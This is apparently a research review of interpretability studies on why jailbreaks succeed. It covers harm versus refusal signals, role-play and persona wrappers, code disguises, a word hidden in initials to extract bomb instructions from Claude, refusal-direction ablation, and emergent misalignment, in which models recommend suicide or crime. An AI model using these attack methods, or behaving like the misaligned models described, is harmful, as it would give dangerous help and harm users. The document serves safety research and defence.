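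One of the reworded prompts asked for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, although Latent Guard flagged it at the end of the request. Gemma-3-12B refused it, but Latent Guard flagged it only at the last marker, where its score tracks whether the model refuses. A strong harm signal can therefore reflect little more than an alarming word in the request, so it is risky to infer from the signal alone that a jailbroken model understood the request.

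### Registering harm and caring about it

Zhao and colleagues call the harm signal the model's "belief" that a request is harmful, which they infer from the cluster an activation falls in. Philosophers usually require more than this for belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that carrying information is not enough, because a belief is a distinct kind of state that is correct only when it is true. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) questions whether internal representations count as beliefs if they don't stably guide behaviour across different prompts. The harm signal does guide at least two kinds of behaviour, refusing and answering a question about harm, but it also responds to the "murder" of a synonym, which is harmless. Given these experiments, it is more cautious to say that the model "registers" harm than that it believes a request is harmful.

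Even if the signal is a belief, it is not an aim. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires, whatever they are, if the belief were true. A locksmith and a burglar can therefore hold the same beliefs about a lock but have different aims.

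A toy calculation shows why measuring the harm signal can't reveal an aim. Suppose a model chose its replies by comparing costs and benefits, and the value it placed on answering was

b − wp

where b is the benefit of pleasing the user, p is the probability of harm and w is how much harm counts. Let b be 1 and p be 0.95. If w is 10, answering is worth −8.5 and the model refuses. If w is zero, answering is worth 1 and the model complies, though it rates the danger exactly as high. Zhao and colleagues' experiments measure and alter something like p. They would give the same results for the harm signal whatever w was, and also for a model that did no weighing and had only learned to apologise when p was high.

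Models' behaviour suggests that recognising a harm often has little effect on whether they help with it. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) scored open models both on identifying a harm and on whether they gave harmful guidance when asked for practical help. Models identified the harm well and still gave substantial guidance in 4% of cases about trafficking, 39% of those about labour abuses and 79% of those about surveillance. A general aversion to whatever the model recognises as harmful would not by itself predict such a wide range. The models might give less weight to the harms of surveillance, treat a request to design a monitoring system as ordinary engineering work, or have had more training in refusing to discuss trafficking.

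Reblitz-Richardson tested whether moral judgement and refusal are linked inside OLMo-3 by copying progressively larger parts of the model's moral representations from one request into a matched one. Copying more shifted the model's moral judgements further, but the effect on refusals levelled off at what a single harm direction could produce. Refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend on a narrow cue of harm rather than on most of the moral content that affects the model's judgements. The result comes from only 42 pairs of requests, and refusals in a Llama model did depend on broader moral content.

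None of this proves that a model doesn't value avoiding harm, since people also do things they believe are wrong. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) traces research on this gap between judgement and action in humans back to a 1980 review. It measures the gap in language models by comparing what a model judges right for someone else with what it does in the same position. Each scenario has a matching version without the pressure to act badly. If a model follows its judgement in that version but abandons it under pressure, it could have a weak aim that something else overrode.

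*Artificial Persons* (2026) suggests a stricter standard, taken from John Rawls's account of citizens who act from principles of justice rather than merely happening to comply with them. Such citizens would keep to the principles even if circumstances were different. By that standard, a model that valued avoiding harm should keep trying to avoid it when a request is reworded, and when the task calls for a warning or a safer design rather than a refusal. Zhao and colleagues' tests could not detect this, because they recorded only whether a model refused and which of two words it chose.

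## What different jailbreaks change inside the model

Because harm and refusal are separate signals, a jailbreak could weaken either one or both. In role-play attacks, the harm signal stays mostly intact while the refusal signal weakens. In a broader study of jailbreaks, successful ones usually lowered the harm signal too. These results differ partly because the attacks differ, and partly because researchers measured the signals at different positions in the prompt and at different layers of the model.

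### Role-play around a visible request

Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four role-play wrappers that presented a harmful request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. Each wrapper gave the model a role, set a scene and added instructions about the answer, but left the request in plain words. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B on two standard sets of harmful requests. Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of requests, depending on the model and the set. The wrappers reduced this to between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over all four.

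The researchers then scored how much of the contrast between harmful and benign requests remained inside the wrapper, with 1 meaning full strength. In the last quarter of the layers, requests that the models had stopped refusing scored 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the markers before the reply. Requests that the models still refused scored 0.26 to 0.30 at those markers. The wrappers therefore weakened the contrast at the markers in both cases, but more when the models stopped refusing.

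The role and the start of the scene come before the request, so unlike a prefill, they could have changed the activations at the request, but they mostly did not. This is evidence that the model still represented the request as harmful. However, the two requests in each pair also contain different words, which would produce some contrast at those words whether or not the model represented the harm.

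Gemma gives the cleanest comparison, because the other models' plain prompts included a short system message that the wrapped prompts lacked. Just before the reply, Gemma's contrast had shrunk to 25% of its original length and scored 0.114. The score is the length ratio multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the old and new contrasts. The cosine was therefore roughly 0.114/0.25, or 0.46, which means the contrast had also turned by about 63 degrees.

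The contrast between harmful and benign requests can shrink because either kind comes to resemble the other. Llama's behaviour suggests that it may have shrunk partly because benign requests came to resemble harmful ones. Within the security exercise's scene and instructions, Llama gave harmful help in reply to 31.4% of the benign requests and useful, safe help in reply to only 14.3%. More than half of its replies were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. A model with a new, harmful goal would give harmful help in reply to benign requests, but a model that was only following instructions could also have done so here, because this wrapper presents any request as something an attacker is attempting and asks for an account of the methods.

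To test whether the weakened signal affected the outcome, the researchers added the missing part of the contrast back at a single layer. In the best settings, the models again refused every request. Removing the contrast's direction from plain harmful requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. Both results are upper limits, because the researchers tried many settings and used the same requests to compute the edits and to test them.

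They also tested a related set of edits on other requests, moving the activations before the reply towards their average for prompts without the scene. These edits reduced harmful answers in all four models, but they also raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Kwon found a similar trade-off with prefills. The settings that best restored refusals of harmful requests, to 71–83%, also made the model refuse 40–50% of harmless ones. The activations before the reply clearly influence refusal, but an edit that makes a model refuse nearly everything has not restored its ability to respond differently to harmful and harmless requests.

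Gemma's results on benign requests are also less bad than the refusal rate alone makes them look. With the military wrapper, the edit raised refusals of these requests from 1.6% to 100%, but the share of replies with useful, safe help rose from 9% to 43%. Before the edit, most replies were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. A refusal can still offer a safe alternative.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested every combination of role, scene and instructions. Adding the scene to the instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 points on average. Adding the instructions to the scene raised it by 53.7 points, and adding the role to both raised it by only 12.4 points. At least in these wrappers, telling the model to play someone else therefore contributed less than the scene or the instructions did, although the rate may have had little room left to rise.

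In Llama, much of the scene's effect passed through three attention heads in one layer. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a prompt without the scene lowered the rate of harmful answers by 56.2 points, while replacing the outputs of random groups of heads had no such effect. The researchers also tested whether the heads' outputs reflect the difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it. When the prompt asked for an analysis, replacing the heads' outputs with those from an instruction to carry out the activity lowered the rate by 43.8 to 59.4 points. But swapping outputs between different wordings of the instruction to analyse also changed the rate, so it remains unclear what the heads respond to.

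### Persona, paraphrase and code

*HARC* compared three kinds of jailbreak by measuring the harm signal at the end of the user's message and the refusal signal at the last marker before the reply. The main results come from layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B showed similar patterns.

Persona framing, which tells the model to act as an AI without restrictions, left the harm signal high and lowered the refusal signal, the same pattern Chowdhury and colleagues found for their wrappers. Semantic rewriting, in which a second language model keeps rephrasing the request until the target answers, pushed the harm signal below zero but left the refusal signal active. A code disguise, which presents the request as a programming task, lowered both signals until the prompts looked much like harmless ones.

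Persona framing fits failed refusal, and the code disguise fits failed recognition. Semantic rewriting fits neither account well. Its lower harm signal suggests failed recognition, but then the refusal signal should have fallen too, and it's unclear why the model answered while that signal was active. Rewriting can also change what the user is asking for, so some rewritten requests may have been less harmful than the originals. In that case, a lower harm signal would be accurate.

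*HARC* also measured both signals during the reply. In answers to the persona and rewriting attacks, the harm signal rose to about the level seen in other harmful answers. With the code disguise it was weaker, but still distinguishable from the signal in harmless answers. The paper concludes that the model "knows what it is producing" even when it missed the harm in the prompt. The measurements don't support so strong a claim. The researchers computed the harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so text about a dangerous subject should score high for its topic alone. They also measured each attack at the token where the signal peaked, which favours high scores.

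### Training the two signals together

If a model registers harm in a jailbreak prompt or in its own reply, developers might be able to train it to refuse whenever that happens. HARC is also the name of a training method built on this idea. For each harmful prompt, training reduces

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the model's activations and the harm and refusal directions, and m is a target value. In an invented example with m at 0.4, a prompt with p_harm at 0.5 and p_ref at 0.1 gives 0 + 0.3, so training leaves the harm signal alone and raises the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, a similar formula penalises both signals when they are positive. The method applies the same formulas to the first 32 tokens of the reply. It also trains on written refusals and penalises changes to the model's predictions on harmless text.

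The formula adds the two terms, so it doesn't make one signal depend on the other. The researchers acknowledge that the link arises only indirectly, during training. After training, the two directions were much more similar in the trained layers.

Average attack success fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. In Llama, ordinary refusal training on the same data achieved much of this improvement without the new method.

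| Test | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic rewriting succeeded | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Persuasive argument succeeded | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Fictional scenario succeeded | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Code disguise succeeded | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Model refused harmless prompts | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

HARC's clearest advantage was that it reduced refusals of harmless prompts, whereas ordinary refusal training more than doubled them. The evaluation left out the persona attack, where the researchers had found the most obvious gap between harm and refusal. Anyone able to retrain the model could also remove HARC's protection with about 160 harmful examples.

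The code disguise remained the hardest attack to stop, which fits the finding that it leaves little harm signal. The researchers' explanation is that training can only strengthen a signal that is already present. The formula doesn't support this, because a cosine changes fastest when two vectors are perpendicular, so training should push strongly on a prompt with no signal. A simpler possible explanation is that the training data didn't include code disguises, which would make this another case of mismatched generalization.

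### Evidence that jailbreaks hide the harm

*Understanding Jailbreak Success*, published in final form in 2026, reached a different conclusion from the studies of role-play. It covered seven chat models, 352 harmful requests and 26 jailbreak types, most of them from Wei and colleagues' work. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the user's message. The exception was MPT-7B, where the signal fell much less.

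The researchers also computed a jailbreak vector for each type of attack by averaging the difference between activations for the same request with and without the jailbreak. The vectors for different attacks were similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. When the researchers subtracted one attack's vector from the activations, other attacks also mostly stopped working. Adding a vector to the activations for plain harmful requests made models answer them. The June 2024 version of the study suggested that different jailbreaks work by different mechanisms, but the 2026 version emphasises what they share.

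Most jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from the harm direction, so the researchers tested how much this mattered. They removed the component along the harm direction from each vector, as in ablation, and subtracted the rest from the activations on jailbreaks that had worked. The table shows the share of these attacks that still succeeded.

| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Vector without its harm part | Random vector |
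|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |
| MPT-7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

Removing the harm part made the vectors much less effective, except in MPT-7B. If a vector had a cosine of −0.5 with the harm direction, the remainder would still be 87% as long, so the shorter length alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The remainder still stopped more attacks than a random vector did, so the jailbreaks must also have something else in common.

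The test also does not show that the attacks succeeded by suppressing the harm direction. Subtracting a vector that points away from harm in effect adds some of the harm direction, which pushes a model towards refusal however the jailbreak worked. The test therefore shows only that adding the harm direction can reverse these attacks.

The size of the drop in the harm signal also did not predict which attacks worked. The signal fell most when the request was one of several writing tasks, yet one such attack on Vicuna 13B succeeded only 33% of the time. In Qwen, a persona attack that succeeded about 96% of the time lowered the signal only a little.

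In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues tested seven attack methods on five models and also found that jailbreaks lead probes to classify harmful prompts as safe. The attacks strengthened components that promote agreement and weakened those that promote refusal, and these changes accompanied the shift in the probes' scores. The researchers count the model as deceived when a probe classifies the attack prompt as safe. However, *False Sense of Security* showed that a change of phrasing alone can make a probe misclassify a prompt, so a probe's error doesn't necessarily mean the model was deceived.

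### Position, layer and type of attack

The findings probably differ partly because researchers measured the harm signal at different points. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged it over the words of the request, whereas *Understanding Jailbreak Success* measured it at the end of the whole message. Many jailbreaks continue after the harmful request. The two attacks that lowered the signal most both ended with a harmless task, such as giving a cookie recipe, so the last activation may mainly have reflected that task, even if the harm signal had been strong several lines earlier.

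The end of the message is also close to the markers where refusal signals form, so activations there might reflect refusal. For this reason, the researchers repeated the analysis with a harm direction averaged over the whole instruction. The harm signal still fell, but by less in every model except MPT-7B. Some of the drop they first measured in perceived harm may therefore have been a drop in refusal.

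The choice of layers could add to this confusion. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* used middle layers, while the two studies that found an intact harm signal used late ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* found that the harm and refusal directions nearly coincide around layer 12 and separate later. If the same is true of the older models, a jailbreak that weakened only refusal would seem to weaken the harm signal too in the middle layers. However, Zhao and colleagues found the two directions almost perpendicular in Llama 2, so this may not apply to every model.

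By contrast, in a small experiment on Llama-3.1-70B, Hoffend (2025) found that the harm signal in jailbreak prompts peaked in the middle layers and fell in later ones, so measurements in later layers should find less harm, not more. Hoffend cautions that the prompts' unusual format alone could have produced this pattern, and that testing this would require harmless prompts in the same format. Chowdhury and colleagues had such a control, which makes their measurements in later layers more convincing.

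The type of attack clearly matters too, since *HARC* measured three attacks at the same positions and layer and found three different patterns. But it can't explain the whole disagreement, because *Understanding Jailbreak Success* found a lower harm signal for persona attacks too, where *HARC* found it intact. To settle this, researchers would need to measure one set of prompts both at the request and at the end of the message, in every layer.

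### When the answer must be a single letter

Some prompts reduce refusals without a disguise or a story. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question both with its four options and as an open question. Llama refused about 10% of the open questions, and Qwen refused about 1%. When the models had to reply with a letter, they almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had usually declined to answer.

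The instruction to reply with a letter caused most of the change. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, its reply had about a 50% chance of beginning with the usual first word of a refusal when it saw only the question and options. Adding the instruction cut this to about 5%. Three wordings of the instruction had much the same effect, whether in the system prompt or the user's message.

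The researchers estimated at each layer which word the model was likely to produce first. In Llama, the first word of a refusal became gradually more likely from about layer 11 for open questions. For multiple-choice questions, that word stayed unlikely, and the correct letter became much more likely between layers 15 and 18. At layer 11, activations for questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in open form but only about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, compared with about 0.03 for harmless questions. The difference between the two forms was much smaller and less certain in Qwen.

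Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that choosing a letter competes with refusing and suppresses it. But the choice can't have suppressed the refusal signal, because the signal was already low at layer 11 and the choice takes shape at layers 15 to 18. The format instruction more likely affects both the signal and the choice.

To test causation, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the chance of a refusal's first word rose from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. In Qwen, refusals did not return. The Llama result is also weaker than it looks, because the chosen heads favour all four letters, so switching them off would make any other first word more likely.

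The study did not measure a harm signal, so we don't know whether the models still represented the questions as harmful. Even a model that aimed to prevent harm might reasonably answer a multiple-choice exam question with a letter but decline to write out the method. The study shows that a formatting instruction can keep the refusal signal low, but this is weaker evidence of a jailbreak than a detailed harmful answer would be.

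### A jailbreak traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of these results come from small open models. In the 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic examined a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its publicly released models. The researchers broke the model's computation into features and graphed how these contributed to each word of the reply.

Researchers first traced how Claude refused a direct request for instructions to make a bomb. The word "bomb" activated features related to weapons. These combined with "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which in turn activated more general features for harmful requests. Those general features made the reply likely to start with "I", the usual first word of Claude's refusals. Features for particular kinds of harm mostly responded to text like that used in pretraining. But dictionaries of features built only from such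 text contained very few features for refusal. This suggests that pretraining taught the model about many separate harms, and fine-tuning connected them to a general signal that leads to refusal.

The user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a short phrase and asked Claude to work out the word and explain how to make one. Claude wrote the word, gave a sentence of general information, and then declined to go into detail. The graphs suggest that separate groups of features each contributed letters, and that no feature combined them into the concept of a bomb before the word appeared in the reply. Claude also assigned about a 10% probability to misspelled endings, which would be odd if it had already worked out the word.

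Even with the word written out, the features for harmful requests were only weakly active. The model had represented a bomb and a request for instructions but apparently had not connected them. When the researchers artificially activated a feature for making a bomb at this point, the features for harmful requests became active and the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most. These results are good evidence that the missing connection mattered, although the intervention used ten times the feature's natural strength.

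The connection formed after the model wrote that it was explaining how to make a bomb. The relevant features then reached about 80% of their strength in the ordinary refusal, but the chance of refusing immediately was only about 5%. One word later, the model backed out in about 30% of its possible continuations. After naming a first ingredient, it almost always continued to the end of the sentence or clause. The features for harmful requests then combined with features that mark the start of a new sentence, and the model refused.

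Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes this as a tension between grammatical coherence and safety. The technical results are more complicated. The model refused directly when the researchers switched off the new-sentence features and held its attention fixed, but it kept complying when they let its attention change as well. The process therefore depends partly on attention, which the graphs leave out.

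This reply contained both kinds of failure. The model began to answer because it had not recognised the request, then continued after recognising it, much as models continue from a prefill. It went back to refusing after one sentence, so the prompt probably had not given it a lasting new goal.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a failed version of the attack, in which the prompt spelled out the dangerous word with spaces between the letters. Claude refused, but the features for making a bomb had no visible role in the refusal. To check this, the researchers asked how to *detect* a bomb, with the word spelled in the same way. Claude refused again and wrongly implied that the user wanted to make one. It did answer this harmless question when the word was hidden in the initials of a phrase. Claude may have learned to refuse spaced-out words because they resemble known jailbreaks,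 but the graphs gave no direct evidence for this. A model can therefore refuse without correctly recognizing what the user wants, and the reverse can also happen.

### How the attacks compare

The table includes adversarial suffixes and prefills, which come after the request and so cannot change the request's activations. Only the three attacks from *HARC* were measured together, so small differences between the other rows mean little.

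| Attack | Recognition of harm | Refusal signal | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play around a visible request | Mostly intact at the request | Much weaker before the reply | Moderate: Chowdhury and colleagues used matched benign requests and interventions, but the edits were not selective |
| Persona framing | Intact in *HARC*, lower in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* | Weaker | Limited: the studies measured at different layers |
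| Semantic rewriting | Weaker | Still active | Limited: rewriting may change the request itself |
| Code disguise | Very weak in the prompt, moderate in the reply | Very weak | Limited to moderate: the attack also resisted HARC training |
| Request among harmless tasks | Much weaker at the end of the message | Not measured separately | Limited: the last words belong to a harmless task |
| Forced single letter | Not measured | Weaker in Llama, uncertain in Qwen | Limited: two small models, and a letter gives little help |
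| Word hidden in initials | Absent at first, then present during the reply | Delayed until a new sentence | Detailed, but from one prompt and one model |
| Adversarial suffix | Unchanged at the request | Much weaker | Limited: one suffix on one small model |
| Prefill | Unchanged at the request | Too weak to stop the reply, but partly restorable | Moderate for small models: Kwon ran the full tests on two |

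## How a model behaves once its refusals are removed

If a jailbreak only stops a model from refusing, the model should otherwise behave as it did before. A jailbreak prompt is a poor way to test this, because its text stays in the conversation and can affect later answers in other ways. Models that rarely refuse even plainly worded requests are easier to study. Researchers make these by ablating the refusal direction in a finished model, by fine-tuning the model to accept harmful requests, or by leaving refusals out of its training.

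### Abilities after ablation

Arditi and colleagues gave their 13 chat models standard tests before and after ablation. MMLU tests general knowledge, ARC tests school science, GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a common misconception. The table shows the change in percentage points for the largest model in each family.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
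|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Most changes on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K were too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, a smaller model, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by up to 5.9 points.

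Arditi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse. When they asked Llama-3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original model rejected the premise, while the ablated model suggested reasons for official secrecy. Since the original model had answered with a correction rather than a refusal, ablation may also have made the model less ready to contradict the user.

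On a random sample of harmless requests, the ablated Llama-3 8B gave nearly the same answers as the original, often word for word. When asked which of five requests they should accept, both versions accepted a detective story and a list of sights in Paris, and rejected an explicit story, instructions for a petrol bomb and a racist manifesto. But the ablated model gave incoherent reasons. For example, it rejected the petrol bomb request because the question was factual and did not call for a creative response.

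This was one question to one model, so it proves very little. The model may have kept a standard for what it should refuse but lost the ability to act on it, or it may have picked out the three requests that assistants usually reject and then made up reasons. To find out which, researchers would need to ask many such questions and compare the model's stated choices with what it does when it receives each request.

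*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared ablation with fine-tuning on a data set that included some harmful answers. The six models were newer than most of those Arditi and colleagues tested, and three of them reason before replying. Ablation reduced refusals more on three of the six models, and fine-tuning did on the other three. Scores on general tests fell by an average of 2.2% after ablation and 13.4% after fine-tuning. The rate of factual errors in summaries rose by 41 percentage points after fine-tuning but fell slightly after ablation.

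The damage from fine-tuning probably had little to do with the loss of refusals. Most of the training data was text from books, which could by itself make a model worse at following instructions. Ablation also lowered scores, mainly in two of the reasoning models, where they fell by about 5.5%. One of these, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, lost some ability even though it still refused 71% of harmful requests, compared with 81% before ablation.

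### Moral judgements

An ablated model could keep its knowledge and still judge right and wrong differently. Reblitz-Richardson found almost no such change in OLMo-3, then ran the same test of 48 moral scenarios on two other models. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ablation eliminated refusals of harmful requests and lowered accuracy on the scenarios from 87.5% to 81.2%, which was within the range for ablating random directions.

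Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate, by contrast, fell only from 90% to 47.5%, and its accuracy fell from 75% to 60.4% (from 36 correct answers to 29). Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 75%. The model's judgements worsened before its refusals declined. At half strength, ablation reduced its correct answers by four but left its refusal rate at 90%.

Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that this Llama model's refusals, unlike OLMo-3's, depend on broad moral content. A refusal direction computed from the Llama model would therefore carry some moral information, and removing that direction would damage moral judgement. The evidence for this link is only a correlation across three models. A probe could still read moral content from Llama's activations perfectly after ablation, so the model retained the information but used it less well.

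### Decisions with nothing to refuse

The strongest evidence that ablation changes more than refusals comes from a harmless task that the original models never refused. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had the original and ablated versions of two models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, predict whether each of 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall, using the same analysts' reports each time. ("Abliteration" is a popular name for ablation made permanent in a model's weights.) The study covered 18 weeks and 21,600 decisions.

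Both ablated models predicted rises more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Fafuła had preregistered this hypothesis. The gap appeared whether the market rose or fell that week, and no version predicted the market better than chance. Both ablated models also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions, but Qwen's stated confidence rose while Gemma's fell very slightly.

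These results count against the simplest form of the prediction, that ablation removes refusals and changes nothing else, but they don't show that the models had new aims. Predicting more rises is a change in bias, and Fafuła notes that it could reflect a general shift towards positive or agreeable answers. Such a shift would fit the UFO example and the finding by Zhao and colleagues that adding the refusal direction pushes a model towards answering "No".

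Fafuła's study used one task, in Polish, and all its ablated models came from one developer whose method is not fully public. It also didn't compare them with models that had a random direction removed. That comparison made Reblitz-Richardson's Llama result convincing, and without it, the shift in optimism Fafuła found might be a side effect of any similar edit.

### From words to actions

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still act on it when it has software tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version of each request was ordinary chat, and another gave the model tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe action when tools were available.

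The matched requests differed in that the versions with tools named the tools to use. Even so, a model with a general aim of preventing harm would probably not decline a request in chat and then carry out a very similar one. Instructions stressing safety nearly closed the gap in Gemma 3 27B, but only reduced it from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B.

The signal along the refusal direction was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and unsafe actions were more likely when it was low. Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its chat level, which prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe actions, depending on the model, mostly by making the model stop using tools rather than use them safely. The direction may account for only part of the behaviour, or the researchers may not have found the best direction. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the one they used made the models refuse harmful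 chat requests *more* often.

Users had requested all the harm in these tests. None of these studies gave an ablated model tools and a harmless job to see whether it would do damage nobody had asked for, which would be a more direct test of its aims.

### Models that never learned to refuse

OpenAI has run a similar test in conversation, using a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. Developers made this version by removing refusals from the training data and then rewarding the model for answering every request. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) gave it 44 prompts designed to draw out misaligned answers, including one that asked what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

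The model's score was 7%. About half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to users who had asked an innocent question about a personal problem. Most of the others were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. On the rest of the prompts, the model showed no general pattern of misalignment.

The low score supports the prediction that a model without refusals otherwise behaves much like other models. But the suicide recommendations are a serious exception, since the users had not asked for anything harmful. The researchers think this behaviour probably spread from the helpful-only training, in which the model learned to give cruel insults and instructions for self-harm on request. Because helpful-only training teaches a model to give harmful answers, while ablation only removes a signal, ablation is the better test of what refusals alone contribute.

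When Wang and colleagues trained the helpful-only model further on harmless data written by people, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times the original. Most of the misaligned answers were still of the same few kinds.

### Emergent misalignment

A model can also become broadly harmful while keeping most of its refusals. This happened when Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They saw no comparable spread of harmful behavior in models they had trained to accept harmful requests.

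In one of the two sets of training data, the user asks for something harmful and the assistant provides it, while in the other, the user asks for ordinary code and the assistant inserts a security flaw without saying so. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code was presented as educational. The effect therefore seems to depend on the assistant harming the person it is supposed to help, and not just on the code being insecure.

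The 20% rate of misaligned answers reported for GPT-4o came from eight questions that the researchers chose for producing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Both were very large, with 235 and 671 billion parameters. The models also learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early usually prevented the misalignment.

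Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, had stronger effects than training it on insecure code. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

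The researchers then trained the helpful-only GPT-4o on the same bad advice, and it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. This rules out the explanation that emergent misalignment is just the result of training wearing away a model's refusals, because the helpful-only model had no refusal training to lose. In separate reinforcement learning experiments on the reasoning model o3-mini, the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the safety-trained one, so safety training may give some protection under that method.

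### Whether refusals survive

Until recently, most studies of emergent misalignment gave a single score, which cannot show whether refusals changed too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured refusals and eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, in eight open models and with 13 sets of training data. They left out test questions on the subject of the training. For each behaviour, they computed

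Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is how often the behaviour occurred before training and r′ is how often it occurred afterwards. A rise from 20% to 44%, for example, gives 0.24/0.80, or 0.3, which means that the behaviour increased by 30% of the maximum possible.

| Model | Average Δ | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −4.1 |
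| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.0 |

Misaligned behaviour rose considerably in several models whose refusal rates hardly changed. Gemma-3-12B refused slightly more often than before. The refusal figures are averages, so they may not show larger drops on the most dangerous requests. In Llama-3.3-70B, Δ for dangerous content alone was 0.275. Training also made the models less coherent, and Domingues and colleagues scored only the coherent answers.

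The two newest models changed least, possibly because developers have begun to solve the problem. However, one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, has an unusual design, and the training method could adjust attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, which may explain why it barely changed. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and misalignment, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more affected. The data may explain the disagreement, since Schreiber and Goldstein mainly used insecure code.

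In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to return a misaligned GPT-4o to normal. Rao and colleagues saw similarly rapid recoveries, but these largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the replies. Emergent misalignment is real in some models, but its size and how easily it can be reversed depend heavily on details of the training.

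### Persona features

To find out what changes inside a misaligned model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They compared the features before and after training on bad advice, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 that had increased most. Ten had especially strong effects. Adding any of them made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting them made the misaligned versions behave better.

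The most powerful feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were active on sarcasm or deliberately bad advice. The change in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main set of experiments.

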